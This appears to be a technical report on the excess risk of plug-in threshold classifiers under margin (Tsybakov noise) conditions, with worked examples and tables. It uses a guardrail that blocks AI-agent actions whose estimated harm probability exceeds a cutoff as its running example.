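# Excess risk of plug-in threshold classifiers under margin conditions

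## Threshold decisions and what a wrong one costs

A guardrail on an AI agent estimates the probability that a proposed action will do harm, and rejects the action when the estimate exceeds a cutoff, say 5%. Statisticians call this kind of rule a plug-in threshold classifier. The right decision depends on the true probability of harm, which is unknown, so the rule uses the estimate as if it were exact. Many spam filters work this way, and so does a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the estimated risk of cancer passes a fixed level.

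Estimation errors change only some decisions, and the loss from a changed decision may be large or nearly zero. Statistical learning theory, which studies prediction from data, gives upper bounds on the total loss. The simplest bound holds for any distribution of cases. Sharper bounds assume a margin condition, which limits how much probability lies close to the cutoff.

### The Bayes rule and the plug-in rule

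Let X be a case drawn at random from those the guardrail will meet: a proposed action, with whatever information comes attached to it. Let Y equal 1 if the action would do harm when carried out, and 0 if it would not. The conditional probability of harm is

η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

that is, the share of harmful actions among all those that look exactly like x. The estimate, which may come from a trained model or from anywhere else, is η̂(x). The cutoff is c, a number between 0 and 1.

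The Bayes rule blocks x when η(x) > c and allows it otherwise. The plug-in rule does the same with the estimate η̂ in place of η. The Bayes rule can't be used in practice because η is unknown, but it is the natural standard of comparison because no rule with the same information has a lower expected cost. Even so, if η(x) = 0.04 and c = 0.05, the Bayes rule allows x, and harm follows 4% of the time. Only more information about the action could lower the expected cost, and that information would change η itself.

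### Where the cutoff comes from

The claim that the Bayes rule is best depends on a link between the cutoff and the costs. Suppose that blocking a harmless action costs a, that allowing a harmful one costs b, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking x then has an expected cost of a(1 − η(x)), and allowing it has an expected cost of bη(x). Blocking is cheaper exactly when bη(x) > a(1 − η(x)), which rearranges to

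η(x) > a / (a + b).

The fraction on the right is the cutoff c. Multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change c, so we can rescale them to sum to one. Blocking a harmless action then costs c, and allowing a harmful one costs 1 − c. A cutoff of 0.05 is therefore right if allowing a harmful action is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, since 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Someone who thinks the ratio is nearer 100 should use a cutoff of about 0.01.

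Correct decisions may also carry costs, for example when a person has to review every blocked action, harmful or not. In that case, a becomes the extra cost of blocking rather than allowing a harmless action, and b becomes the extra cost of allowing rather than blocking a harmful one. Both must be positive. If only one is, the same decision is best at every probability, so there is no cutoff to set. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains when a table of such costs is reasonable and how to avoid an economically incoherent one.

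With the rescaled costs, the expected cost of allowing x minus the expected cost of blocking it is

(1 − c)η(x) − c(1 − η(x)) = η(x) − c.

When η(x) is above the cutoff c, allowing has a higher expected loss than blocking by η(x) − c, and when η(x) is below c, blocking has the higher expected loss by c − η(x). A wrong decision at x therefore adds |η(x) − c| to the expected loss, which is the distance from the true probability to the cutoff. At η(x) = c the two decisions have the same expected loss, so a tie can be broken either way.

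A wrong decision is either a missed harm, where the plug-in rule allows an action that the Bayes rule would block, or a needless block, where it blocks an action that the Bayes rule would allow. Both terms describe the decision, not the outcome. If η(x) = 0.06 and the plug-in rule allows x, this is a missed harm, even though no harm follows 94 times in 100. Its excess cost is only 0.01, because blocking x would also have had a substantial expected cost.

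Now let g be any rule and g* the Bayes rule. Where they agree, they cost the same, so only disagreements contribute to the difference in expected cost. That difference is the excess risk of g:

excess risk = E[ |η(X) − c| · 1{g(X) ≠ g*(X)} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 when it fails. The quantity inside the average is never negative, which proves that no rule beats the Bayes rule. The probability that g and g* differ is the disagreement mass. Excess risk weights each disagreement by its distance from the cutoff, so a rule can disagree with the Bayes rule often and lose little by it, provided the disagreements fall close to the cutoff. (Disagreements at exact ties add to the disagreement mass and nothing to the excess risk.)

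Excess risk is measured in rescaled costs, so multiplying it by a + b converts it to the original units. If a pointless refusal costs 10 dollars and a harm costs 190, an excess risk of 0.001 is 20 cents per action.

Most of the published theory treats only the symmetric case, c = 1/2, and counts mistakes instead of adding up costs. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers*, write the excess probability of misclassification as the average of |2η(X) − 1| over disagreements. This is twice the excess risk defined above at c = 1/2, because they count each mistake as 1 and this report counts it as 1/2. Bounds in the literature therefore tend to have an extra factor of 2. Györfi (2018), in *Nonparametric Decisions*, labels the outcomes +1 and −1 and works with D = 2η − 1, which absorbs the 2. His bounds look like the ones here but refer to errors in D, which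 are twice the errors in η.

### How large an error has to be

Suppose that the plug-in rule decides x wrongly. Then

|η̂(x) − η(x)| ≥ |η(x) − c|.

A decision can be wrong only if the estimation error is at least as large as the distance from the true probability to the cutoff. For a missed harm, η̂(x) ≤ c < η(x), so the distance from the estimate to the true probability includes the distance from the cutoff to the true probability. For a needless block, η(x) ≤ c < η̂(x), and the same reasoning applies.

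A large error, however, need not produce a wrong decision. Take an action with η(x) = 0.08 and a cutoff of 0.05. An estimate of 0.9 is off by 0.82 but adds no excess risk, because both rules block the action. An estimate of 0.045 is off by 0.035 and produces a missed harm, with an excess risk of 0.03. An estimate of zero would produce the same missed harm and the same excess risk, because the size of the error no longer matters once the estimate is on the wrong side of the cutoff.

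Nowak (2009), in *Plug-in Rules and the Histogram Classifier*, makes the same point by plotting η and its estimate against the level 1/2. Where both curves lie on the same side of 1/2, the gap between them can be arbitrarily wide without affecting the classifier's error rate, so the estimate only has to cross 1/2 where η does.

### A bound with no margin condition

Putting the inequality for wrong decisions into the formula for excess risk gives a chain of three steps:

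excess risk = E[ |η(X) − c| · 1{wrong} ]
≤ E[ |η̂(X) − η(X)| · 1{wrong} ]
≤ E|η̂(X) − η(X)|
≤ √E[ (η̂(X) − η(X))² ].

The first step replaces the distance to the cutoff in each wrongly decided case with the estimation error, which is at least as large. The second adds the errors in the correctly decided cases. The third uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the mean absolute value of any random quantity is at most its root mean square. The excess risk of a plug-in rule is therefore at most the mean absolute error of its estimate, which is at most the root mean squared error. If a guardrail's estimates are off by 0.01 on average, its excess risk is at most 0.01, whatever the cutoff and mix of actions.

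Audibert and Tsybakov, and also Nowak, state the version with the mean absolute error, with the factor 2 that belongs to c = 1/2. The root-mean-square version is weaker but often more convenient, because squared error against outcomes can be measured. Györfi shows that the mean squared difference between an estimate and the observed outcome equals the mean squared difference between the estimate and the true conditional probability η, plus a term that does not depend on the estimate. The difference between two estimates' mean squared errors is therefore the same whether the errors are measured against η or against the observed 0s and 1s.

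The bound also implies that if the mean absolute error goes to zero as the data grows, so does the excess risk. Nowak applies this to the histogram classifier, a crude method that divides the space of cases into M equal cubes and estimates η in each cube by the share of positive outcomes seen there. If the number of cubes and the number of examples per cube both grow without limit, the mean absolute error goes to zero and the classifier's risk approaches that of the Bayes rule.

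The argument for two actions gives a tighter bound than a more general one. Györfi proves that, for any number of outcomes and any table of costs, the excess risk is at most twice the largest cost times the sum of the mean errors of the estimated probabilities. His proof compares true expected costs with estimated ones, and uses only the fact that the plug-in decision minimises the estimated cost. With two outcomes and c = 0.05, the largest cost is 0.95 and the errors in η̂ and 1 − η̂ are equal, so the general bound is 3.8 times the mean absolute error. The bound from the chain above is the mean absolute error itself.

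### The running example

The rest of this report uses an example in which the true harm probability η(X) of a proposed action is uniform on [0, 0.1] and the cutoff is 0.05, so half of the actions lie above the cutoff. The example describes the actions only by the distribution of η, because excess risk depends on a case only through η(x) and its estimate η̂(x).

The Bayes rule blocks the upper half and has an expected cost of 0.035 per action, with about 0.012 from harms among the allowed actions and 0.023 from blocking harmless actions. A guardrail that blocks everything and one that allows everything both have an expected cost of 0.0475, so each has an excess risk of 0.0125. A rule that reversed the Bayes rule at every action would have the largest possible excess risk, 0.025, which is the average distance to the cutoff. These figures give the scale for every bound that follows. In this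 example, a guarantee that the excess risk is at most 0.01 is only slightly better than the 0.0125 that results from removing the guardrail altogether.

The table compares four estimates of η with the bound.

| Estimate η̂ | What the plug-in rule does | Excess risk | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η + 0.01 for every action | blocks needlessly when η is between 0.04 and 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
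| 0.05 for every action | allows everything | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| η up to 0.05, and 0.05 for everything higher | allows everything | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0 for actions up to the cutoff, 1 for those above it | agrees with the Bayes rule | 0 | 0.475 | 0.654 |

In the third row, the mean absolute error bound is exact. The estimate is correct when η(x) is below the cutoff and equals the cutoff when η(x) is above it, so the error equals the distance to the cutoff in every wrongly decided case and is zero in all others. The root mean squared error is still larger than the excess risk because the errors vary in size. If instead every action has η(x) = 0.06 and every estimate is 0.05, the plug-in rule allows everything, and the excess risk, the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error are all 0.01. So a constant multiple of the mean absolute error cannot bound the excess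 risk in all cases if the constant is below one.

The first row is closer to what a decent but slightly miscalibrated estimator might produce, and its bound is too large by a factor of 20. Nearly all of the slack comes from the nine in ten actions whose estimates are off by 0.01 but whose decisions don't change. The remaining tenth are blocked needlessly, and their average distance from the cutoff is 0.005, half the size of the error.

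The estimates in the last row are very inaccurate, yet the rule based on them has zero excess risk at a cutoff of 0.05. Suppose the losses from the two kinds of error change, and the right cutoff becomes 0.08. Because the estimates are all 0 or 1, the rule still blocks every action with η above 0.05. It now needlessly blocks those between 0.05 and 0.08, and its excess risk rises to 0.0045. An estimate with a small mean absolute error keeps the excess risk small after such a change, because the bound holds at every cutoff at once. This is a good reason to estimate η well even when the present decision does not require it.

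### Why deciding can be easier than estimating

Nowak sums up the gap between the two tasks as "Classification is easier than regression", where regression means estimating η itself. The usual reference is the 1996 textbook *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* by Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi. Döring, Györfi and Walk cite its section on the subject in *Exact rate of convergence of kernel-based classification rule* to explain why. How fast the excess risk falls depends on how η behaves near the decision boundary, the set of cases where η equals the cutoff.

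For a fixed distribution of cases and any sequence of estimates whose root mean squared error r tends to zero, the excess risk shrinks faster than r, meaning that the ratio of excess risk to r tends to zero. The argument splits the wrongly decided cases by whether they lie within a small distance t of the cutoff.

- Cases within t of the cutoff, exact ties aside, contribute at most r · √P(0 < |η(X) − c| ≤ t) to the excess risk, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
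- A wrong decision further away than t needs an error larger than t. The probability of such an error is at most r²/t², and so these cases contribute at most r · r/t.

Dividing the sum by r leaves √P(0 < |η(X) − c| ≤ t) + r/t. For any fixed t, the second term vanishes as the estimates improve. The first term can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough t, because the probability that η(X) lies within t of the cutoff without equaling it tends to zero as t does.

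The result does not carry over to the mean absolute error. In the running example, take an estimate that is exact except for actions with η between 0.05 and 0.05 + s, where it equals 0.05. Its excess risk and mean absolute error are both 5s² for every s up to 0.05, so their ratio stays at one as s shrinks. The root mean squared error is √(10s³/3), so the excess risk is 27% of it at s = 0.01 and 2.7% at s = 0.0001. Döring and colleagues state their comparison in terms of the mean absolute error, which holds well for errors spread over all the cases, as in the first row of the table, but a general guarantee needs the squared error.

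Decisions can be good even when the estimates do not converge to the true probabilities. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of action, one always harmful and one never harmful. An estimator that smooths across similar cases gives full weight to examples of the same kind and a smaller weight w to examples of the other kind. Even with unlimited data, its estimates of the probability of harm settle at 1/(1 + w) for the harmful kind and w/(1 + w) for the harmless kind, instead of 1 and 0. With a cutoff of 1/2, the decisions are still correct for any w below 1. With a cutoff of 0.05, the estimate for the harmless kind passes the cutoff once w exceeds 1/19, so the rule blocks every action and the excess risk is 0.025. When the true probability is below the cutoff, the estimate can be too high by at most the cutoff itself before the decision changes, and a guardrail built to catch rare harms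 has a low cutoff.

Audibert and Tsybakov report a theorem by Yang for the case where only the smoothness of η is known. Under general assumptions, no classifier, plug-in or not, can have a faster worst-case rate than the one that follows from the margin-free bound. This does not contradict the argument above, which keeps the distribution fixed while the estimate improves. In a worst-case analysis, the least favourable distribution may change with the sample size, so there is always one with plenty of probability where the current estimates cannot tell the two sides of the cutoff apart. The argument above also gives no rate, because the probability near the cutoff may fall very slowly as t shrinks. A guarantee with a rate has to specify how fast that probability falls, and the margin condition does this.

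## The margin condition and how to read its exponent

The margin condition puts a ceiling on the share of cases whose true harm probability lies close to the cutoff without equalling it. It holds with exponent α ≥ 0 and constant C₀ > 0 if

P(0 < |η(X) − c| ≤ t) ≤ C₀ t^α for all t > 0.

The distance t is on the probability scale, so with a cutoff of 0.05, t = 0.01 picks out the actions with η between 0.04 and 0.06. The left-hand side is the share of such actions, excluding those exactly at the cutoff. The exponent α determines how fast the upper bound falls as t shrinks. Halving t halves the bound when α = 1 and quarters it when α = 2. The constant C₀ scales the bound. In the running example, the share of actions within t of the cutoff is 2t/0.1 = 20t until t reaches 0.05, so the condition holds with α = 1 and C₀ = 20.

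Audibert and Tsybakov, like most authors, write the condition with c = 1/2. The arguments below work for any cutoff, because they use only the distance |η(X) − c|. The condition is also called "low noise", which suits a cutoff of 1/2 because outcomes are hardest to predict where η is near 1/2, so the noisy cases are also the ones near the cutoff. The name is misleading at a cutoff of 0.05, where an action with η = 0.5 has the noisiest possible outcome but is easy to decide because it is far from the cutoff.

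Because the condition is an upper bound and no distance exceeds 1, a population that satisfies it with one exponent also satisfies it with every smaller one and the same C₀. The margin exponent of a population usually means the largest exponent for which the condition holds. At α = 0, every population satisfies the condition with C₀ = 1, so it places no restriction on the population. Some versions, including the one in Yan's lecture notes *Fast rate under margin condition*, require the inequality only up to some distance t₀. This can change the constant but not the exponent, because the inequality holds at every distance if we replace C₀ with the larger of C₀ and t₀^(−α).

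### Ties and the hard margin

The condition leaves out exact ties because either decision on a tie adds no excess risk. Suppose the cutoff is 0.05, half of all actions have η = 0.05 exactly, and the others have η = 0 or η = 0.2. The first half are ties, and the rest are at least 0.05 from the cutoff. If ties counted, the share of actions within t of the cutoff would be at least 1/2 for every t > 0, so no positive α would work.

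This allowance no longer applies if the cutoff moves slightly. At a cutoff of 0.051, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 18.6 instead of 19, half of the population sits 0.001 from the cutoff, so for α = 1 the constant in the margin condition must be at least 0.5/0.001 = 500.

The hard margin, often written as α = ∞, is the opposite extreme from α = 0. No case lies within some distance t₀ of the cutoff, except possibly exactly at it. A population with a hard margin satisfies the condition for every finite α with C₀ = t₀^(−α), so the constant grows quickly with α. With t₀ = 0.01, C₀ is 100 at α = 1 and 10,000 at α = 2.

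### Where the condition came from

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, trace the condition to Mammen and Tsybakov's 1999 paper, *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, and credit Tsybakov's 2004 paper with refining it. Many authors therefore call it Tsybakov noise. The hard margin is usually named after Pascal Massart, for a 2006 paper by Massart and Nédélec, though Hanneke and colleagues also cite a 1988 paper for it. Since 1988, computer scientists had been using a special case in which each correct label flips with the same probability, below one half.

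Massart and Nédélec also gave the first general error guarantee under the weaker Tsybakov condition, for a rule that picks the candidate classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample. Their upper and lower bounds differed by a logarithmic factor, and Hanneke and colleagues closed that gap in 2026.

The hard margin is too strict for many real problems, because some images are blurry and some sentences are ambiguous. Hanneke and colleagues compare the two conditions on logistic regression, where η is a fixed S-shaped function of a score. The hard margin requires that the score never come near the value where η crosses the cutoff, while the margin condition allows this if it is rare.

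### Computing the exponent

**A linear crossing gives α = 1.** Let x be a single number describing the action, with probability density at most f, and let η be a straight line of slope a that crosses the cutoff. Then η(x) is within t of the cutoff exactly when x is within t/a of the crossing point. This has probability at most 2ft/a, so α = 1 and C₀ = 2f/a. The running example fits this case if x is uniform on [−1, 1] and η(x) = 0.05 + 0.05x. The density is then 1/2 and the slope is 0.05, so C₀ = 20.

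The same holds with many features. Döring and colleagues prove that α = 1 if the density is bounded, the decision boundary has finite surface area, and η moves away from the cutoff at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The cases with η within t of the cutoff then lie in a thin shell around the boundary, whose volume is roughly the boundary's area times a thickness proportional to t.

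The constant depends on the cutoff even when the exponent does not. In logistic regression, the slope of η with respect to the score is c(1 − c) at the cutoff, which is 0.25 at c = 0.5 but only 0.0475 at c = 0.05. If the density of scores at the crossing point is f in both settings, the share of cases with η within a small t of the cutoff is about 8ft at c = 0.5 and 42ft at c = 0.05. A guardrail with a low cutoff therefore tends to have more cases within a given distance of the cutoff, unless scores are sparse there.

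**A power-law crossing gives α = 1/b.** If |η(x) − c| grows as the b-th power of the distance from the crossing point, then η(x) is within t of the cutoff when x is within a multiple of t^(1/b) of that point, and the share of such cases is of order t^(1/b). For example, with x still uniform on [−1, 1], the curve η(x) = 0.05 + 0.05x³ flattens as it crosses the cutoff. It has b = 3 and α = 1/3, and 27% of actions have η within 0.001 of the cutoff, compared with 2% in the running example. A curve that crosses with infinite slope, such as the square root of |x| taken with the sign of x, has b = 1/2 and α = 2.

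**If η touches the cutoff at one point and falls away quadratically in d dimensions, α = d/2.** In an example from Audibert and Tsybakov, X is uniform on a d-dimensional ball and η falls below the cutoff by an amount proportional to the squared distance from the centre. With our cutoff and a ball of radius 1, this could be η(x) = 0.05 − 0.05‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The cases within t of the cutoff fill a smaller ball of radius √(20t), which holds a share (20t)^(d/2) of the volume. The exponent is large in high dimensions because very little of a ball's volume lies near its centre. However, η never exceeds the cutoff in this example, so the Bayes rule allows everything and there is no boundary to find.

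**A lump permits any α, but C₀ may have to be large.** Suppose that a share m of the actions has η at exactly distance s from the cutoff, and all others are further away. Nothing lies closer than s, so this is a hard margin and every α is allowed. But the condition at t = s requires C₀ ≥ m/s^α. If m = 0.1 and s = 0.01, with the other 90% at a distance of 0.05, the smallest valid C₀ for α = 1 is 20, set by the condition at t = 0.05. It is 1,000 for α = 2 and a billion for α = 5, both set by the lump at t = 0.01.

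| η near the cutoff | α | C₀ | Share within 0.001 | Share within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight crossing (running example) | 1 | 20 | 2% | 20% |
| cubic crossing | 1/3 | 2.7 | 27% | 58% |
| square-root crossing | 2 | 400 | 0.04% | 4% |
| quadratic touch, d = 1 | 1/2 | 4.5 | 14% | 45% |
| quadratic touch, d = 10 | 5 | 3.2 million | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| lump of 10% at 0.01, rest at 0.05 | any | 20 at α = 1; 1,000 at α = 2 | 0 | 10% |

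The constants can't be compared across different exponents. The cubic crossing has the smallest C₀ in the table but by far the most actions near the cutoff. It makes more sense to compare C₀t^α at a distance t about the size of the estimation error. If the estimates can be off by 0.01, the lump exposes 10% of actions to a wrong decision and the square-root crossing 4%, even though the lump's exponent can be as large as one likes. If they can be off by only 0.001, the lump exposes fewer actions than the square-root crossing. An exponent without its constant therefore describes only what happens as errors go to zero, and a guardrail's errors may be nowhere near that small.

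The exponent also depends on both the population and the cutoff. In the cubic example, α is 1/3 at a cutoff of 0.05, but if the costs change and the cutoff moves to 0.08, η crosses it with a positive slope and α is 1. For very small t, the share of actions with η within t of the new cutoff is about 9.4t. The constant in the margin condition still has to be about 21, because when t exceeds 0.03 this share includes the many actions with η near 0.05. Since the cutoff is set by the costs of the two errors, two operators with the same stream of actions but different costs can have different margin exponents.

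### Why a smooth crossing limits α

Proposition 3.4 of Audibert and Tsybakov limits how high the exponent α can be when η crosses the cutoff. Here, η crosses the cutoff at a point if every neighbourhood of the point contains cases with η above the cutoff and cases with η below it. Suppose the density of X is bounded above and bounded away from zero on the region where cases occur, and η is smooth of order β. If α·min(1, β) > 1, then η cannot cross the cutoff inside the region. When β is 1 or more, the slope of η is bounded, so a crossing inside the region rules out any α above 1.

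The reason is easiest to see by walking across the boundary. Let the slope of η be at most L.

1. Near the crossing point there is a small patch of cases with η clearly below the cutoff and another with η clearly above it, because η is continuous.
2. Connect the two patches with parallel lines. Along each line, η has to climb from c to c + t at some point.
3. Since the slope is at most L, that climb takes a distance of at least t/L, and all the way along it η is within t of the cutoff without equalling it.
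4. Adding up over the lines, and using the fact that the density has a positive minimum, the share of cases within t of the cutoff is at least some constant times t.

The margin condition would require this share to be at most C₀t^α, which is impossible for small t when α > 1. When β < 1, the climb may take a distance as short as a multiple of t^(1/β), and the same argument gives α ≤ 1/β.

Audibert and Tsybakov (2014), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, also treat an η that reaches the cutoff without crossing it. If it does so inside the region, α·min(1, β) can be as large as the dimension d but no larger. The quadratic touch, with α = d/2, is within that limit. They also describe populations that taper to a corner where η meets the cutoff. A corner in many dimensions contains few cases, so the exponent can again be as high as d for a smooth η.

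A smooth η can cross the cutoff with α above 1 only if the population thins out at the crossing. If the density falls to zero there as the k-th power of the distance, and η crosses linearly, then α = k + 1. An empty corridor between the cases above the cutoff and those below it is sufficient for a hard margin, and Audibert and Tsybakov believe it is close to necessary. So a claim that a guardrail's population has α = 3 is mostly a claim that borderline actions are very rare, and that rarity would need an explanation. Actions with a spread of risk levels, as in the running example, give α = 1.

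### An equivalent form in terms of disagreements

The condition so far concerns the population alone. It has an equivalent form about decision rules: for every rule, the disagreement mass is at most a constant times the excess risk to the power α/(1 + α), if ties don't count as disagreements. Let q be the disagreement mass without ties and R the excess risk. The proof in Yan's notes splits the disagreements at a distance t from the cutoff. The nearer ones have a total probability of at most C₀t^α. Each of the others adds more than t to the cost, so

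R ≥ t(q − C₀t^α).

This holds for every t, so we can choose the t at which C₀t^α = q/2. The inequality becomes R ≥ (q/2)·(q/(2C₀))^(1/α), which rearranges to

q ≤ 2 · C₀^(1/(1+α)) · R^(α/(1+α)).

Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Beyond Tsybakov*, integrate the inequality over all distances instead of splitting at a single one. In the notation used here, this replaces the factor 2 with ((1 + α)/α)^(α/(1+α)), which never exceeds 1.45. In the running example, the bound becomes q ≤ √(40R). A rule that takes the wrong action exactly when the true probability is within 0.01 of the cutoff has q = 0.2 and R = 0.001, so the bound holds with equality. For the estimator that adds 0.01 to every probability, q is 0.1 and the bound is 0.14.

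Conversely, suppose that q ≤ K·R^(α/(1+α)) for every rule. The rule that disagrees with the optimal rule exactly where 0 < |η(X) − c| ≤ t has disagreement mass q = P(0 < |η(X) − c| ≤ t) and excess risk R ≤ tq. Substituting this bound on R and solving for q gives q ≤ K^(1+α)·t^α, which is the margin condition with C₀ = K^(1+α).

With a hard margin, the exponent α/(1 + α) becomes 1, and q ≤ R/t₀. With α = 0, the exponent is 0, and a rule with a tiny excess risk may still disagree with the Bayes rule on a large share of cases. Learning theorists value this form because the sampling noise in comparing a rule with the Bayes rule comes only from cases on which they differ.

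### Converting between conventions

α means different things in different papers. Δ denotes the distance |η(X) − c|. All rows of the table describe the same property, except in how they treat ties, and most of their sources take c = 1/2.

| Form of the condition | Used by | Relation to the α used here | Exponent in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(0 < Δ ≤ t) ≤ C₀t^α | Audibert and Tsybakov | the same | α = 1 |
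| P(Δ ≤ t) ≤ C·t^(a/(1−a)) | Hanneke and colleagues; Yan | a = α/(1 + α) | a = 1/2 |
| disagreement mass ≤ K·(excess risk)^a | Hanneke and colleagues, as the "Bernstein class condition" | a = α/(1 + α) | a = 1/2 |
| excess risk ≥ k·(disagreement mass)^κ | the row above, solved for the excess risk | κ = (1 + α)/α | κ = 2 |
| P(2Δ ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α | Döring and colleagues | same exponent, with C = C₀/2^α | α = 1 |
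| P(2Δ ≤ t) ≤ B·t^(a/(1−a)) | Mohri and Zhong | a = α/(1 + α), with B = C₀/2^α | a = 1/2 |

Papers that use the form with a/(1 − a) usually call their exponent α as well, so the two conventions are easy to confuse. An exponent of 1 in that form is the hard margin, whereas in Audibert and Tsybakov's it is the ordinary linear crossing. A paper that restricts its exponent to values between 0 and 1 is using the a/(1 − a) form. The Bernstein condition also differs in scope, because it applies only to the rules in a chosen class, not to every rule.

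Döring and colleagues distinguish a strong margin condition from a weak one. The strong one is the fifth row of the table, and ties count against it. The weak one, which they credit to Kohler and Krzyżak, bounds an average instead of a probability. In terms of Δ, it requires that

E[Δ · 1{Δ ≤ t}] ≤ C·t^(1+α).

The left-hand side is the excess risk of a rule that misclassifies every case within t of the cutoff. In the running example it is 10t². Ties contribute nothing because Δ is zero there, so they need no separate exclusion.

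The strong condition implies the weak one, since Δ is at most t wherever the average counts it. For α > 0, the weak condition allows the same exponents as the version of the strong condition that excludes ties, and only the constant differs. Cases with Δ between t/2 and t contribute at least t/2 each to the average, so their share is at most 2C·t^α. Adding the corresponding bounds for the intervals from t/4 to t/2, from t/8 to t/4 and so on gives P(0 < Δ ≤ t) ≤ 2C·t^α/(1 − 2^(−α)).

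### A condition on the rule as well as the population

Mohri and Zhong object that the margin condition is too pessimistic when the rules under consideration already decide the borderline cases correctly. They propose a "model margin", which for a rule g and a case x is zero if g agrees with the Bayes rule, and otherwise is the difference between the probabilities of the Bayes rule's label and g's label. With a cutoff of 1/2, that difference is 2Δ. Their condition bounds the probability that the model margin is positive and at most t by the usual B·t^(a/(1−a)), but only for rules in a given class. The bound on disagreement mass from the previous subsections still holds for those rules.

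An example shows that the new condition is strictly weaker. Let X be uniform on [0, 1] and η(x) = 1/2 + kx^b, with k between 0 and 1/2, so the Bayes rule always predicts the positive label. The share of cases with 2Δ ≤ t is (t/(2k))^(1/b), so the margin exponent is 1/b. For any fixed exponent above zero, the ordinary condition therefore fails when b is large enough. But if the class contains only the Bayes rule, its model margin is zero everywhere and the new condition holds trivially.

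This counterexample proves little beyond a logical point, because a class containing only the best possible rule leaves nothing to learn. A more useful example keeps the same η and takes all rules that predict the positive label up to some threshold of at least 1/2 and the negative label after it. All but the one with the largest threshold are wrong somewhere, but only where x is above 1/2 and η is well away from the cutoff. This infinite class has a hard model margin even though the population has a low exponent. A class that contains the reverse of the Bayes rule gains nothing, because that rule's model margin is 2Δ everywhere and the two conditions therefore coincide, apart from ties. The size of the gain depends on knowing where the candidate rules go wrong, which for a deployed guardrail is about as hard to find out as η itself.

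### Estimating α from data

The theorems above take the population's α and C₀ as given. Users rarely know either value, but for some purposes they don't need to. Yan's notes analyse the rule that picks, from a finite list containing the Bayes rule, the candidate with the fewest errors on a sample. Its guarantee improves as α grows, but the procedure never uses α. The first plug-in classifier that Audibert and Tsybakov study doesn't use α either, because the width over which it averages neighbouring cases depends on the smoothness of η, the dimension and the sample size. Their second procedure searches over a grid of candidate functions and needs α to set the grid's spacing. So not knowing α need not make the decisions worse, but the user can't tell how good the guarantee is.

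The exponent is hard to estimate directly because we don't observe η. Using the spread of the estimates η̂ around the cutoff instead can be completely misleading. In the running example, the estimator that outputs only 0 and 1 appears to have a hard margin of 0.05, but the true exponent is 1. Random errors in η̂ can also fill in a real gap around the cutoff.

Labelled outcomes help, but it takes many of them to estimate η precisely. For a group of actions that share the same η near 0.05, the share of harmful outcomes among n of them has a standard error of about √(0.0475/n), so a standard error of 0.01 takes about 475 labelled outcomes and one of 0.001 takes about 47,500. Suppose we replace 1% of the running example's population with actions at η = 0.05 exactly. The constant for α = 1 stays at about 20. If those actions have η = 0.0501 instead, the constant rises to about 120. Distinguishing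 the two populations would take several million labelled outcomes from that 1% alone, and the constant grows without bound as the offset shrinks. Therefore, no finite sample can give an upper bound on C₀ or a lower bound on α without further assumptions about η.

Cases too close to the cutoff to resolve have little effect on the excess risk, because each one adds very little when misclassified. The 1% in the example can add at most 0.01 × 0.0001, or one millionth.

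It is more useful to estimate the share of cases near the cutoff at a distance comparable to the estimator's error than in the limit. If the uniform error is at most ε, every case with η within t of the cutoff has an estimate within t + ε of it. The share of estimates in that wider band is therefore an upper bound on the share of cases within t of the cutoff, and it can be measured without labels. For the estimator that adds 0.01 to every probability, with t = ε = 0.01, the wider band runs from 0.03 to 0.07 and holds 40% of actions, while the true share is 20%. The weakness of this method is that ε has to be obtained separately.

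An exponent fitted to such shares depends heavily on the range of distances used. For the lump in the earlier table, the share doesn't change between t = 0.01 and t = 0.02, so the fitted exponent is 0. Between t = 0.025 and t = 0.05 the share rises tenfold, which gives an exponent of 3.3.

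## From errors in the probability to excess risk

A plug-in rule decides a case wrongly only if its estimation error is at least as large as the distance from the true probability to the cutoff. The margin condition limits how many cases have a true probability within any given distance of the cutoff. Together these facts give bounds on excess risk that can shrink faster than the estimation error. Audibert and Tsybakov prove two such bounds, which they call comparison lemmas, for a cutoff of 1/2. Their proofs work at any cutoff c once we drop the factor of 2 that comes from counting each mistake as 1.

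The margin condition helps most when we can bound the estimation error at every point, and it doesn't help at all when we know only the mean absolute error.

### A limit on every error

Suppose that no estimate is off by more than ε, and let Δ again stand for the distance |η(X) − c|. Every wrongly decided case then has Δ ≤ ε, and so

excess risk = E[ Δ · 1{wrong} ]
≤ E[ Δ · 1{0 < Δ ≤ ε} ]
≤ ε · P(0 < Δ ≤ ε)
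≤ C₀ε^(1+α).

The first inequality adds the cases near the cutoff that the rule gets right. The second replaces each distance with its largest possible value, and the last applies the margin condition. The same steps without the factor Δ bound the disagreement mass, apart from ties, by C₀ε^α.

Halving ε halves the most that a wrong decision can contribute to the excess risk, and it divides the bound on the probability of cases that could go wrong by 2^α. The bound on excess risk therefore falls by a factor of 2^(1+α), which is four when α = 1. With a hard margin t₀ and ε < t₀, the classifier can differ from the optimal one only at ties, where both decisions have the same risk, so its excess risk is exactly zero.

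In the running example with ε = 0.005, the bound on excess risk is 20 × 0.005² = 0.0005 and the bound on disagreement mass is 10%. The true worst case is an excess risk of 0.00025, which occurs when the rule gets every action within 0.005 of the cutoff wrong. The bound is larger because the second inequality replaces each action's distance from the cutoff with 0.005, while the average distance is 0.0025. The bound is attained for some other populations. If 10% of actions have η = 0.055, the rest are at least 0.05 from the cutoff, and the guardrail gives the 10% an estimate of 0.05, then α = 1 and C₀ = 20 still hold and the excess risk is 0.0005. The weak margin condition bounds the second line of the chain directly, so it gives the exact worst case of 10ε² in the running example.

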